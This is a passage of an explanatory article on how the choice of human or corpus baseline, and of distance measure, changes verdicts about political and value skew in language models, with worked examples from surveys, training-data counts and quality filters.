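# Choosing the reference baseline when comparing language model values with human values

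## What a reference baseline is

A reference baseline is the set of answers a researcher compares a language model's answers with to judge whether the model's values are skewed. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to produce more text; chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People ask these assistants about abortion, taxes and religion, so researchers have given them the questionnaires that pollsters give to people. Many of the studies report a lean, most often to the left. But a lean is always relative to a baseline, and the studies use different ones: the text the model learned from, a chosen collection of writing, a national survey, one party's voters, or the middle of a political test.

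Early research on bias in language models mostly looked for stereotypes, such as whether a model links certain occupations to one gender. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work that compares whole distributions of answers. People answer a subjective question in different ways, and researchers test whether the model's answers are distributed similarly. To do this, they must first choose which people to compare the model with.

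Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, and add that the same thing can deviate from one standard and meet another. For example, a self-driving car that has learned only from Pittsburgh is biased relative to driving in the United States as a whole, but may not be biased relative to driving in Pittsburgh. They also use the word "bias" neutrally, without implying that anything is wrong. Women hold 7.8% of jobs in aerospace engineering and 97% in speech and language pathology. Both figures deviate from women's share of the population, but calling either one unjust requires a moral standard and further facts.

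Other writers include a moral standard in the baseline itself. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), which proposes a way of removing bias from model outputs, defines bias as systematic deviation from a reference distribution of "intended, justified, or normatively fair responses". A poll of Americans is not such a distribution, because the fact that a view is average does not make it right. Skew, in the plain sense, is a signed gap between a model's position and a named baseline on a stated scale, and calling that gap a fault requires a separate argument.

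### The four parts of a claim

"This model leans left" is shorthand for saying that the model's answers to a given set of questions, asked in a given way, lie to the left of a chosen baseline by some amount on a chosen measure. Changing the questions, the elicitation method, the baseline or the measure of distance can change the verdict even if the model stays the same.

Changing the questions alone can change a model's apparent political position. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that models' answers leaned left on a Swiss policy questionnaire but agreed with centrist parties on real referendum proposals.

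The elicitation method is the way a researcher gets a position out of the model, and its effect depends on how developers trained the model. Pre-training on text produces a base model, which continues whatever passage it receives. Post-training then uses demonstrations and people's preferences to turn the base model into an assistant. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) put 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center survey to three base models and their post-trained counterparts. In one test, each model replied in free text as a survey participant would, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's answer options. In a separate test, each model stated what share of people would choose each option.

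For the largest pair, two versions of a model named Olmo, the base model came closer to the human answers in the free-text test. On average, about 27% of its answers would have to change to match the human distribution, against 43% for the assistant. When the models had to state directly what share of people gave each answer, the assistant did better, with 19% against 22%. The ranking reversed even though the questions, the people and the measure stayed the same. Stating the shares is also a different kind of task, because it tests how well a model predicts other people's opinions. A model could do that perfectly even if its own answers all fell on one side.

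Researchers can choose from many baselines. Comparing a model with its training corpus, the text it learned from, helps to show whether the model reproduces the leanings of that text or changes them. Curated text is a smaller collection chosen for a purpose, such as a set of interviews. National survey samples represent a country's adults, and *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies among the ready-made human references. A demographic group is a subset of such a sample, such as Protestants or people with high incomes. A uniform baseline is an artificial respondent that chooses every option equally often, which gives the score expected from random guessing.

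A baseline can also be a standard of neutrality, such as a parliament, a referendum result or the zero point of a political test. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), answers that ignored what the question asked also landed near the centre of the Political Compass, a popular two-axis test. A score near the centre can therefore reflect moderate views or be uninformative about the model's views.

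### Signed gaps and alignment scores

A measure can keep the direction of a difference or throw it away. The signed gap keeps it:

gap = model − baseline

If 45% of a model's answers favour a policy and 60% of a population favours it, the gap is −15 points. The finding often depends on the sign. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, changes to the prompt made the models' shift larger or smaller but never reversed its direction, and an unsigned measure would not have shown this.

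An alignment score measures closeness only. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced a version that several later studies adapt, and *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) puts it in a general form that accepts any measure of distance:

alignment = average over all questions of (1 − distance ÷ largest possible distance)

The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two distributions are identical. In the example above, it would be 0.85. A model at 75% would get the same score, so the score doesn't show which way a model leans.

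A signed gap can also be zero when the model and the baseline disagree. Suppose everyone in the baseline picks the middle of a five-point scale, while the model's answers are split evenly between the two ends. The averages are equal, so the gap is zero, but none of the model's answers match the baseline.

### What the common measures leave out

The Wasserstein distance is the least work that turns one distribution into the other, where moving an answer by one option costs one unit and moving it by two options costs two. With options numbered from 1 to N,

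W = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₙ₋₁ − Qₙ₋₁|, with n = N

where Pₖ is the share of people who chose option k or a lower one, and Qₖ is the model's share. Division by N − 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* uses this measure because survey options usually have an order, from "a great deal" down to "not at all". The measure ignores direction, and in this form it treats every step on the scale as equally long. It does not suit options without an order, such as a list of religions. For those, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) switches to total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change, however far they had to move.

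The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the human share p and the model share q option by option:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It ignores the order of the options. It also gives a different result if p and q trade places, and it has no upper limit. If a model never picks an option that some people pick, the divergence is infinite, which can easily happen when a researcher samples only a few dozen answers. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both troubles by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, a = (p + q)/2:

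JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖a) + ½ KL(q‖a)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence gives the same result in both directions and, with logarithms to base 2, never exceeds 1. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020) uses its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, for those reasons. Readers can confuse the two because the initials JSD can stand for either. A divergence of 0.25, for example, is a distance of 0.5.

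Jensen-Shannon distance still ignores the order of the answer options. In an extreme case, everyone in the baseline answers "a great deal" on a four-option scale, one model always gives the neighbouring answer, and another always says "not at all". The normalised Wasserstein distance from the baseline is one third for the first model and 1 for the second, but the Jensen-Shannon distance is 1 for both. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the two distances with equal weight, which is a reasonable hedge, though the average is hard to put into words.

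The choice of distance measure can change how models compare with a baseline. Grief-Albert and colleagues checked whether their base models' free-text answers were closer to the human distribution than a uniform baseline was. The answers were closer in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in 11 of 21 by total variation distance, which ignores the order of the response categories.

Pearson correlation works on a list of questions instead of a single one. It takes one number per question, such as the share in favour, and measures whether the model's shares mⱼ rise and fall along with the baseline's shares bⱼ:

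r = Σ(mⱼ − m̄)(bⱼ − b̄) / √[Σ(mⱼ − m̄)² · Σ(bⱼ − b̄)²]

Here m̄ and b̄ are the averages over the list. Because the formula subtracts each side's own average, a constant shift does not affect the correlation. If people favour three proposals at 30%, 50% and 70%, and a model favours them at 50%, 70% and 90%, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model is 20 points higher on each. A model at 45%, 50% and 55% also gets a perfect 1. The correlation can be high even when the skew is large, so an audit that reports only r has not tested for skew.

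All these measures use totals for each question, so they can't show whether the people who favour one policy also favour another. A model could match every total and still combine opinions in ways that hardly anyone does.

### When a new baseline reverses the verdict

Let m be the model's position, and let b₁ and b₂ be two baselines on the same scale, with b₁ the lower. The gap m − b₁ is positive when the model lies above b₁. The gap m − b₂ is negative when the model lies below b₂. So the two gaps point in opposite directions exactly when

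b₁ < m < b₂

that is, when the model lies between the baselines. Outside that interval a switch of baseline changes the size of the gap and leaves its direction alone.

A survey question about a US Supreme Court case illustrates the condition. On November 25, 2020, the Court voted five to four to block New York's pandemic limits of 10 and 25 people at religious services (SCOTUSblog, *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn, New York v. Cuomo*). The following April, Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2022) surveyed 2,158 American adults about this case and others for *A decade-long longitudinal survey…*. They asked whether a state may ban worshippers from meeting in person, given that the First Amendment protects the free exercise of religion. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) put the same question to language models in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*. They report that 53.6% of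 the survey's respondents took the Court's side, as did 77.4% of Republicans and 29.0% of Democrats.

Suppose a hypothetical model sides with the Court in 45% of its answers. With only two options, the normalised Wasserstein distance is the absolute value of the gap, so the alignment score is easy to compute.

| Baseline | Share on the Court's side | Model's signed gap | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
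| Republican respondents | 77.4% | −32.4 points | 0.676 |
| The nine justices | 55.6% | −10.6 points | 0.894 |
| All respondents | 53.6% | −8.6 points | 0.914 |
| Uniform baseline | 50.0% | −5.0 points | 0.950 |
| Democratic respondents | 29.0% | +16.0 points | 0.840 |

The model is 8.6 points below the public and 16 points above Democrats. A headline could correctly place it to the left of the American public or to the right of Democrats on this question. Its best alignment score is with the respondent that answers at random.

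Text can serve as a baseline for the same question. Xu and colleagues retrieved 96 documents on the case from Dolma, an open training corpus. The documents' average support for the ruling was 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5. Converting that linearly to a percentage gives about 64%, which would put the model 19 points below the baseline. But an average over documents is not a share of people, and researchers must also choose how to convert the scores.

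The survey figures also have limitations. The target population is American adults, but the sample consists of volunteers from an online panel, whom the polling firm YouGov matched and weighted to resemble that population. Jessee and colleagues count people who lean towards a party as its members, and a stricter definition could change both party figures. The survey question is broader than the ruling, which concerned New York's caps on attendance while an appeal was pending. The interviews took place five months after the ruling, so some answers may be reactions to it.

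Noise can create an apparent reversal or hide a real one. The simple formula for sampling error gives the public's 53.6% a margin of about two points either way. The model's share may be far less certain. With 30 answers per question, the number that Xu and colleagues collected from each model, the margin around 45% is about 18 points either way, which is larger than the model's gap with the public or with Democrats. Distinguishing 45% from 53.6% would take about 130 independent answers, even if the survey figure were exact.

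Over many questions, the condition holds for the average positions, as long as every question is scored in the same direction. The Court's side was conservative in the Diocese case but liberal in Bostock v. Clayton County, which barred employers from firing people for being gay. If a model's support for the Court's side was 10 points above the public's in both cases, it would favour the Court by 10 points more than the public on average, but would lean neither left nor right of the public.

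Changing the baseline can also reverse which of two models is closer to it, depending on which side of their midpoint the baseline falls. For models at 40% and 60%, the midpoint is 50%. The lower model is closer to Democrats, who fall below 50%, and the higher model is closer to the public, which falls above it. The 20-point difference between the models doesn't depend on the baseline, which cancels when you subtract one model's gap from the other's.

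The Supreme Court's political position, like a model's, can look different depending on the baseline. Jessee and colleagues estimate that in 2010 the Court was roughly halfway between Republicans and Democrats and almost exactly at the position of the average American, which put it to the right of Democrats and to the left of Republicans. By April 2021 it had moved to 0.73 standard deviations to the right of the average American, close to the average Republican, so it was to the right of both Democrats and the public.

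Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2026), in *Is the Supreme Court veering rightward?*, extended the surveys to 2025 and found that the gap between the Court and the public narrowed and widened from year to year, although the median justice stayed the same after 2021. Their scale sets the average respondent at zero in every wave. A change in the gap may therefore come from the justices, the public or the cases on the docket, and the gap alone does not show which.

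### Values from a list and values from text

A survey is a top-down measurement because it fixes its questions in advance. In top-down measurement, the researcher starts from a fixed list of values and scores each text or model against it. Bottom-up measurement extracts whatever values appear in the text. Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024) built a tool for each approach, described in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora and LLMs*.

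Their top-down tool is a classifier that receives a text and a value statement and decides whether the text supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers trained it on 19,804 labelled pairs. It scored 0.97 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, on a test set of value statements, but only 0.78 and 0.71 on two sets of tweets. When a study compares different kinds of writing, such as a model's essays and people's tweets, part of the gap may therefore be the classifier's own error.

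For the bottom-up tool, three annotators wrote out the themes they found in 512 paragraphs, and the researchers fine-tuned two small language models on most of this data. The tool extracts observations ("Colostrum [the first milk after a birth] boosts newborns' immune systems"), evaluations ("Hospitals in urban areas are corrupt") and agendas ("Mothers should feed colostrum to their newborns"). Two judges could tell the annotators' themes from the models' themes no better than chance. However, the test covered only 32 paragraphs, and one of the annotators wrote better agendas than the models.

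Friedman and colleagues then applied both tools to pairs of opposed texts, and the pairs show why a single text is not enough. One pair came from interviews with mothers in India, with 25 documents giving reasons for feeding a newborn colostrum and 25 giving reasons for cow's milk. The cow's-milk documents supported the statements that cow's milk is clean and that colostrum is dirty. A reader who saw only those documents would think both statements were distinctive of the cow's-milk position. But the colostrum documents also supported the statement that cow's milk is clean, and contradicted only the one that colostrum is dirty.

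GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote comments for and against standardised admission tests. These followed a similar pattern, with strong support for fair admissions on both sides. Because the researchers told GPT-4 which side to take, the comparison shows how the two positions differ, but it isn't evidence of what position GPT-4 would take without such instructions.

A top-down list often comes with a comparison population. The World Values Survey, for example, has put its questions to people in many countries for decades. It asks about trust in the World Health Organization but cannot ask about every institution, so a model could differ from people on topics it leaves out. Bottom-up extraction can find those topics, but there may be no survey answers for comparison. The baseline then has to be a new survey or another body of text run through the same tool. Friedman and colleagues kept a survey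 possible by having the tool write every theme as a statement that a person could agree or disagree with.

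## Comparison with the web text models learn from

When a model's answers lean left, the cause may be that its training corpus leaned left too. To test this, researchers use the corpus as the baseline. They sample its documents, classify the stance of each one, and compare the totals for each issue with the model's answers. A large gap suggests that something other than the corpus moved the answers, such as post-training or the way the researchers asked the questions.

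This comparison only works for models whose developers have published the training text. Xu and colleagues made it for documents about Supreme Court cases. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled from whole corpora in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026).

### Counting left and right documents

Ceron and colleagues chose three open model families whose corpora do not overlap. Falcon 2 learned from a web collection called RefinedWeb, and Pythia from a collection called the Pile. OLMo 3 learned from Dolma 3 and then from Dolmino 3, a smaller, more heavily filtered set. Only OLMo 3 came with its post-training data. Its supervised fine-tuning set contains example conversations for the model to imitate, and its preference set contains better and worse answers to the same prompts.

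The researchers drew 500,000 random documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of the others, except the preference set, which was small enough to process whole. They excluded code, mathematics and text that was not in English. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the researchers used the other model's label. If one label was left and the other right, they used Gemma's. "Neutral" covers recipes and football reports as well as political writing without a clear side.

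The last column below is the left share, L / (L + R), where L and R are the numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents.

| Corpus | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio | Left share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 473,837 | 18,196 | 10,260 | 1.77 | 64% |
| Dolmino 3 | 188,107 | 5,758 | 3,472 | 1.66 | 62% |
| RefinedWeb | 194,335 | 6,089 | 2,676 | 2.28 | 69% |
| The Pile | 174,849 | 7,807 | 3,060 | 2.55 | 72% |
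| Supervised fine-tuning set | 144,927 | 3,289 | 523 | 6.29 | 86% |
| Preference set | 223,736 | 4,205 | 941 | 4.47 | 82% |

All six sets contain more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, and the two post-training sets are the most one-sided. About 2.5% of documents in the post-training sets lean either way, compared with an average of 5.4% in the four pre-training sets.

The left and right shares exclude neutral documents, which make up 94% of the Dolma 3 sample. The shares also differ between versions of a corpus. In the pre-training sample for the earlier OLMo 2, 73% of the non-neutral documents leaned left. So a model's developers can shift this baseline by several points between releases even if public opinion hasn't changed.

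### Errors in the labels

Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on 2,923 human-labelled American news articles. The classifier identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and mostly misclassified the rest as neutral. On 145 left- or right-leaning documents from Dolma, it identified 89% of the right-leaning ones and 81% of the left-leaning ones. The table therefore probably understates the left share. Dividing the left and right counts for Dolma 3 by the fraction of each that the classifier identified would raise the left share from 64% to 66% using the Dolma test figures, or to 69% using the news figures.

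That correction ignores neutral documents that the classifier wrongly marked as leaning. In the news test, 14% of neutral articles got a left or right label. The rate must be far lower in Dolma 3, where only 6% of all documents got such a label, but even a low rate would matter because neutral documents are so common. At a rate of 2%, about 9,000 of the 28,456 documents marked as leaning would actually be neutral. The Dolma test set contained no neutral documents, so it can't be used to estimate the rate. The reported interval for the Dolma 3 ratio, 1.73 to 1.82, accounts only for sampling error.

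As a check, the researchers counted documents from the 94 most visited US news outlets, which they had sorted into left and right by the labels on the outlets' articles. Left-leaning outlets supplied 85% of these documents in Dolma 3, 86% in RefinedWeb and 80% in Dolmino 3. This supports the direction of the result, but much of the imbalance comes from the list of outlets. Because 74 of the 94 were classed as left-leaning, they would supply 79% of the documents even if every outlet contributed equally.

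### What a correlation of 0.88 shows

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' positions using 239 policy statements from voting advice applications (websites that match voters with parties) in seven European countries. Each statement belongs to one or more of eight policy issues. They put every statement to the models in six wordings with 12 instructions and sampled 30 answers for each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model's stance on an issue is its average answer, on a scale from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour).

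For the documents, another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether each one supported or opposed the policy. The corpus stance is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S and O are the numbers of supporting and opposing documents. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, so the stance is 0.59. These labels contain errors too. GPT-5.4-mini's precision, the share of its labels that were right, averaged 78% across the issues and fell to 69% on law and order.

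Ceron and colleagues then computed the Pearson correlation across the eight issues for seven pairs of model and corpus, and the average was 0.88. The correlation ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 across the stages of OLMo 3, and was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia. The researchers attribute Pythia's result, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, to its many invalid answers. Five of the seven pairs come from OLMo 3, so the average mostly describes one model family.

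Eight issues are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Falcon 2's has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98, so the relationship could be anywhere from moderate to nearly perfect.

The way the issues are scored is a bigger problem. Support is the left-wing position on four of them (welfare, the environment, open foreign policy and a liberal society) and the right-wing position on the other four (free markets, law and order, spending restraint and limits on migration). A left-leaning corpus tends to score above zero on the first four and below zero on the rest, and so does any left-leaning model. So the points form two clusters, and the correlation is high whether or not the model follows the corpus issue by issue.

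A hypothetical model makes the size of this effect clear. Suppose it takes the left-wing side with exactly the same strength on every issue, 0.5 on the first four and −0.5 on the others. It has learned nothing about which issues the corpus feels strongly about—

or, more exactly, on which issues the documents are most one-sided. Yet with the document counts for RefinedWeb, its correlation with the corpus is 0.91, higher than Falcon 2's 0.88. The published coefficients are therefore good evidence that corpus and model lean the same way overall, and weak evidence of anything finer. Scoring all eight issues in the left-wing direction before computing the correlation would test whether a model leans furthest where its corpus does. Ceron and colleagues do report one sign of this: law and order has a weak stance in most of the corpora and in most of the models.

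We also cannot use the correlation to trace a model's views to its own corpus. The four pre-training corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model should correlate about as well with a corpus it was not trained on. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation does not show that changing the data would change the model.

### Changing the data on purpose

Experiments can show causation because the researcher controls the training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differed. They built 11 post-training corpora in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained three base models on each.

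If a model copied the mixture of answers in its corpus, a corpus with 70% Democratic answers would produce a model that sided with Democrats 70% of the time. On questions that the corpus covered in different wording, the models overshot, giving answers that were on average 5 to 14 points more lopsided than the corpus, depending on the model and the pair of groups. On questions that the corpus did not cover, the answers moved in the same direction but fell short of the corpus by 4 to 18 points in eight of nine cases. The training method also affected the results, and the overshoot largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

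So the data do cause a lean, but its size need not match the imbalance in the data. A model may lean further left than its corpus even if its developers added no lean themselves. However, these corpora were small sets of tidy survey answers, and the same numbers may not apply to trillions of words of web text.

Another experiment trained a model on ordinary prose. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) compares two versions of the model Qwen3-8B, one further trained on political text from Wikipedia and the other on matching text from Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. In debates with simulated users, the Wikipedia version adopted left-leaning users' positions more often than right-leaning users', by 13.1 percentage points. The Grokipedia version adopted right-leaning users' positions more often, by 1.2 points. The researchers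 kept the prompts and users the same, so the training text probably caused the difference.

### Prompts that differ from the training text

A model can also appear to depart from its corpus because the researcher's prompts are unlike the text it learned from. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, demonstrated this with Stable Diffusion, an early model that makes pictures from short descriptions. For 62 occupations, they compared the percentage of women in generated images, G, with the percentage in training images, T:

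amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

A positive result means the generated images are further from an even split than the training images. The average was 12.57 percentage points at first, so the model seemed to greatly exaggerate the imbalance in its data.

The prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned gender, while about 60% of the training captions did. People writing captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. For example, captions mentioned it for 68% of female mechanics but 30% of male ones. Women made up 25% of engineers across all the training images but only 10% where the caption left gender out, the same share as in the model's images. The same job title could also mean different things. A "president" in the training data could run a basketball team or a local business association, whereas the model usually drew a head of state.

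Seshadri and colleagues made the two sides more alike in several ways:

| Training captions compared with the prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 points |
| The captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 points |

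The last figure slightly understates the model's amplification, because a caption that mentions a woman already specifies the gender to draw. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05 points. The model stayed the same throughout, so most of the apparent amplification had come from the comparison.

Like an alignment score, the formula ignores direction, so a change from 30% women to 70% would count as zero amplification. Seshadri and colleagues excluded occupations whose imbalance reversed in this way from their averages. However, changing the prompt could also shift the results from a majority of men to a majority of women. Women made up 9.4% of the results for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and 65.1% for "A photo of an attorney at work".

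Studies of text have the same difficulty. Ceron and colleagues compare news articles, blogs and other documents with one-sentence policy statements that models are asked to agree or disagree with. The statements come from European politics, while the instructions for classifying documents define left and right by the two main American parties. Wording also affects the comparison, since *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that replacing a politically loaded term in a question moved models towards the side associated with the new term, and sometimes reversed their position. The match would be closer if a base model continued real documents and the same classifier were run on the continuations. Any remaining gap would then be harder to attribute to the prompts.

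### Values inherited from a base model

When a corpus is private, researchers can still compare a later model with the base model it was trained from. This can show which values remained after further training, but not which documents those values came from.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models, which score possible answers by how much people would like them. Developers make a reward model by training an existing language model on people's choices between answers, and they use its scores to train assistants. The paper reports that reward models keep value biases from the existing model's pretraining, even after being trained on people's choices.

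The researchers had ten reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, score single-word replies to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", while the Gemma-based models favoured words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, which suggests that the scores reflect preferences and not just how familiar the words are. Before any post-training, the Llama and Gemma models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words.

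Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human choices, the gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off without closing. Largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 choices or more. A clear gap remained in another team's pair of reward models after more than 630,000 choices, although that team used a method that preserves more of the original model.

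The evidence for inheritance is strong here because the human choices were the same and only the starting model differed. But it concerns one-word answers and mainly one pair of values. Because it compares Llama with Gemma and has no human baseline, it can't show whether Llama puts too much weight on freedom or Gemma too much on love. The researchers also didn't look at the training text, so the difference could come from the documents or from another choice the developers made in pre-training.

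Inherited values may also be present when a model's answers look neutral. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The model still distinguished between partisan positions internally, but post-training had stopped that distinction from affecting its answers. An audit of the answers alone would detect the change from the base model but miss the internal distinction that remained.

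Values can pass between models through text with no political content. Liu and colleagues had models with known leanings answer school mathematics problems and other ordinary test questions, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the leanings. A classifier that detects political documents would label such training data neutral, so a baseline built from its labels would leave out one source of the model's values.

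### Why documents are not people

Even a perfect count of left- and right-leaning documents would not measure opinion the way a poll does. A reporter can quote a senator at length without agreeing with her. Topics can also affect the labels. The people who labelled the news articles for Ceron and colleagues' test considered which issues an article covered, because some issues get more attention from one side. Left-leaning documents in the corpora dealt more often with affordable housing and minority rights, and right-leaning ones with taxation, gun laws and Christianity. The share of documents labelled left-leaning therefore reflects both what people write about and what they think, whereas everyone in a poll answers the same question.

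Web text also gives some people far more weight than others. Someone who posts every day counts hundreds of times, and someone who never writes online doesn't count at all. Duplicate articles add to this imbalance. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million articles from state media (outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences) in the FineWeb collections of web text. Removing duplicates across the collections would leave 58 million.

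Their study is one of the few sources of data on who publishes this text. State media accounted for only 0.19% to 0.6% of English pages between 2013 and 2025, too little to explain the left share in Ceron and colleagues' corpora. State media can be a major source in smaller languages, accounting for 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. Not all of this text is propaganda, since state media also supplied 7.7% of the text in Norwegian Nynorsk, all of it from editorially independent broadcasters.

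The mix of publishers can change without any change in public opinion. Among English state media pages, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of the rise came in 2016, when those outlets' pages more than doubled, and part in 2024, when many independent publishers blocked the programs that collect web pages. Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year, which affects the exact figures, but the 2022 classification also gives a steep rise, from 33% to 82%.

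Governments can also influence a corpus by restricting what other people write. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages, notes that Russian law punishes public dissent from the state's position on LGBT rights. Russian web pages on the subject therefore overrepresent the official view and can't show how many Russians share it. A model that matched those pages perfectly would have no skew relative to its corpus, but its values could still differ widely from those of the Russian public.

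This can affect what models tell their users. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that commercial models answered more positively about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. Across countries, models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, but Li and colleagues report that the same team also further trained a model on Chinese state-coordinated media, and that it became more favourable to the Chinese government.

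An auditor would need to know who wrote a corpus, and how those people differ from everyone else, to use it to represent a population. Web addresses identify publishers at best, and the Pile and OLMo 3's two post-training sets do not include web addresses.

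## Comparison with curated text

An auditor can compare a model with curated text instead of a sample of the whole web. Developers collect pages they consider well written, and researchers collect interviews or forum posts to represent a community. In both cases, the values in the collection depend partly on how the collector chose the texts. A set of newspaper editorials contains a lot of political argument because the collector chose editorials, so a model that resembles it may not resemble newspaper readers, or even journalists.

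### Text filtered for quality

People can't review billions of web pages, so developers train a classifier to pick out the good ones. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia articles and popular web pages from random pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Pages that resembled the first group were more likely to enter the training corpus.

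Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. A school's address links its articles to census data, which is rarely possible for web pages. Average scores were higher for large schools, city schools, and schools in areas with expensive homes and many graduates. Each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values or a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the score. Together, the school characteristics explained 14% of the variation between schools. The newspapers weren't a random sample, since they all used the same website template.

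The subject of an article mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Filtering this way probably leaves a corpus with more election commentary and less personal experience, which matters if it serves as a baseline for values. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets got similar scores, so the filtering doesn't select for accuracy.

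In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out who had made each site. They then ran ten filters on another page from the same site. Six of the filters judged quality and four checked whether the page was in English. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, a filter unrelated to occupation would have removed about 10% of each occupation's pages. One filter, a GPT-3-style classifier, removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of real estate agents'. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring 10%, 38% of news correspondents' pages remained.

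Some of the differences involved religion. A set of simple rules from the language model Gopher, covering such things as length and repetition, removed 26% of all individuals' pages but only 16% of those by self-described atheists. When the researchers kept only the 10% of pages that one English-language filter scored as most clearly English, they kept 32% of the pages by self-described Christians. Neither filter measures religion, but either could change the religious balance of a collection. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, whereas developers usually apply several in a row, so the combined effect could be larger or smaller.

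### Newer filters

Both studies examined filters from 2023 or earlier. More recent filters often rely on a language model's ratings of text quality. *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes the training of a small language model, explains that the FineWeb-Edu collection consists of pages judged educational by a classifier trained on ratings from Meta's Llama 3. An auditor who uses FineWeb-Edu as a baseline is therefore partly comparing one model with another model's ratings. SmolLM2's developers mixed FineWeb-Edu with a more conversational collection, in a ratio of 60 to 40, because that mix did well on standard tests and not to represent any population.

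Formatting can also affect selection. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) found that rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia would change whether FineWeb-Edu's filter accepts them in about 7% of cases, letting in pages it would otherwise have excluded.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 filters on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Thirteen scored it lower than they scored the English associated with white Americans. This result is uncertain because a dialect classifier picked the documents. In another web corpus, three native speakers found features of African American Language in under a third of the documents they checked that the classifier had marked with similar confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names.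 The documents in the filter test were also about a third shorter than the comparison documents, and *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that quality classifiers can respond to length.

The native speakers also judged that 51% of the texts with genuine dialect features probably did not come from a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts. Text in a community's language is sometimes written by people outside that community.

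These studies measured authors, topics and dialects, not political stances, so they don't show that filtering moves a corpus to the left or right. Filtering doesn't necessarily cause a large shift, since the heavily filtered Dolmino 3 had nearly the same left-leaning share as Dolma 3.

### Verdicts from a Reddit forum

On r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum, people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict, usually "you're the asshole" or "not the asshole", and vote on one another's replies. Researchers can take the verdict in the top-voted reply as the human answer and compare a model's verdict with it.

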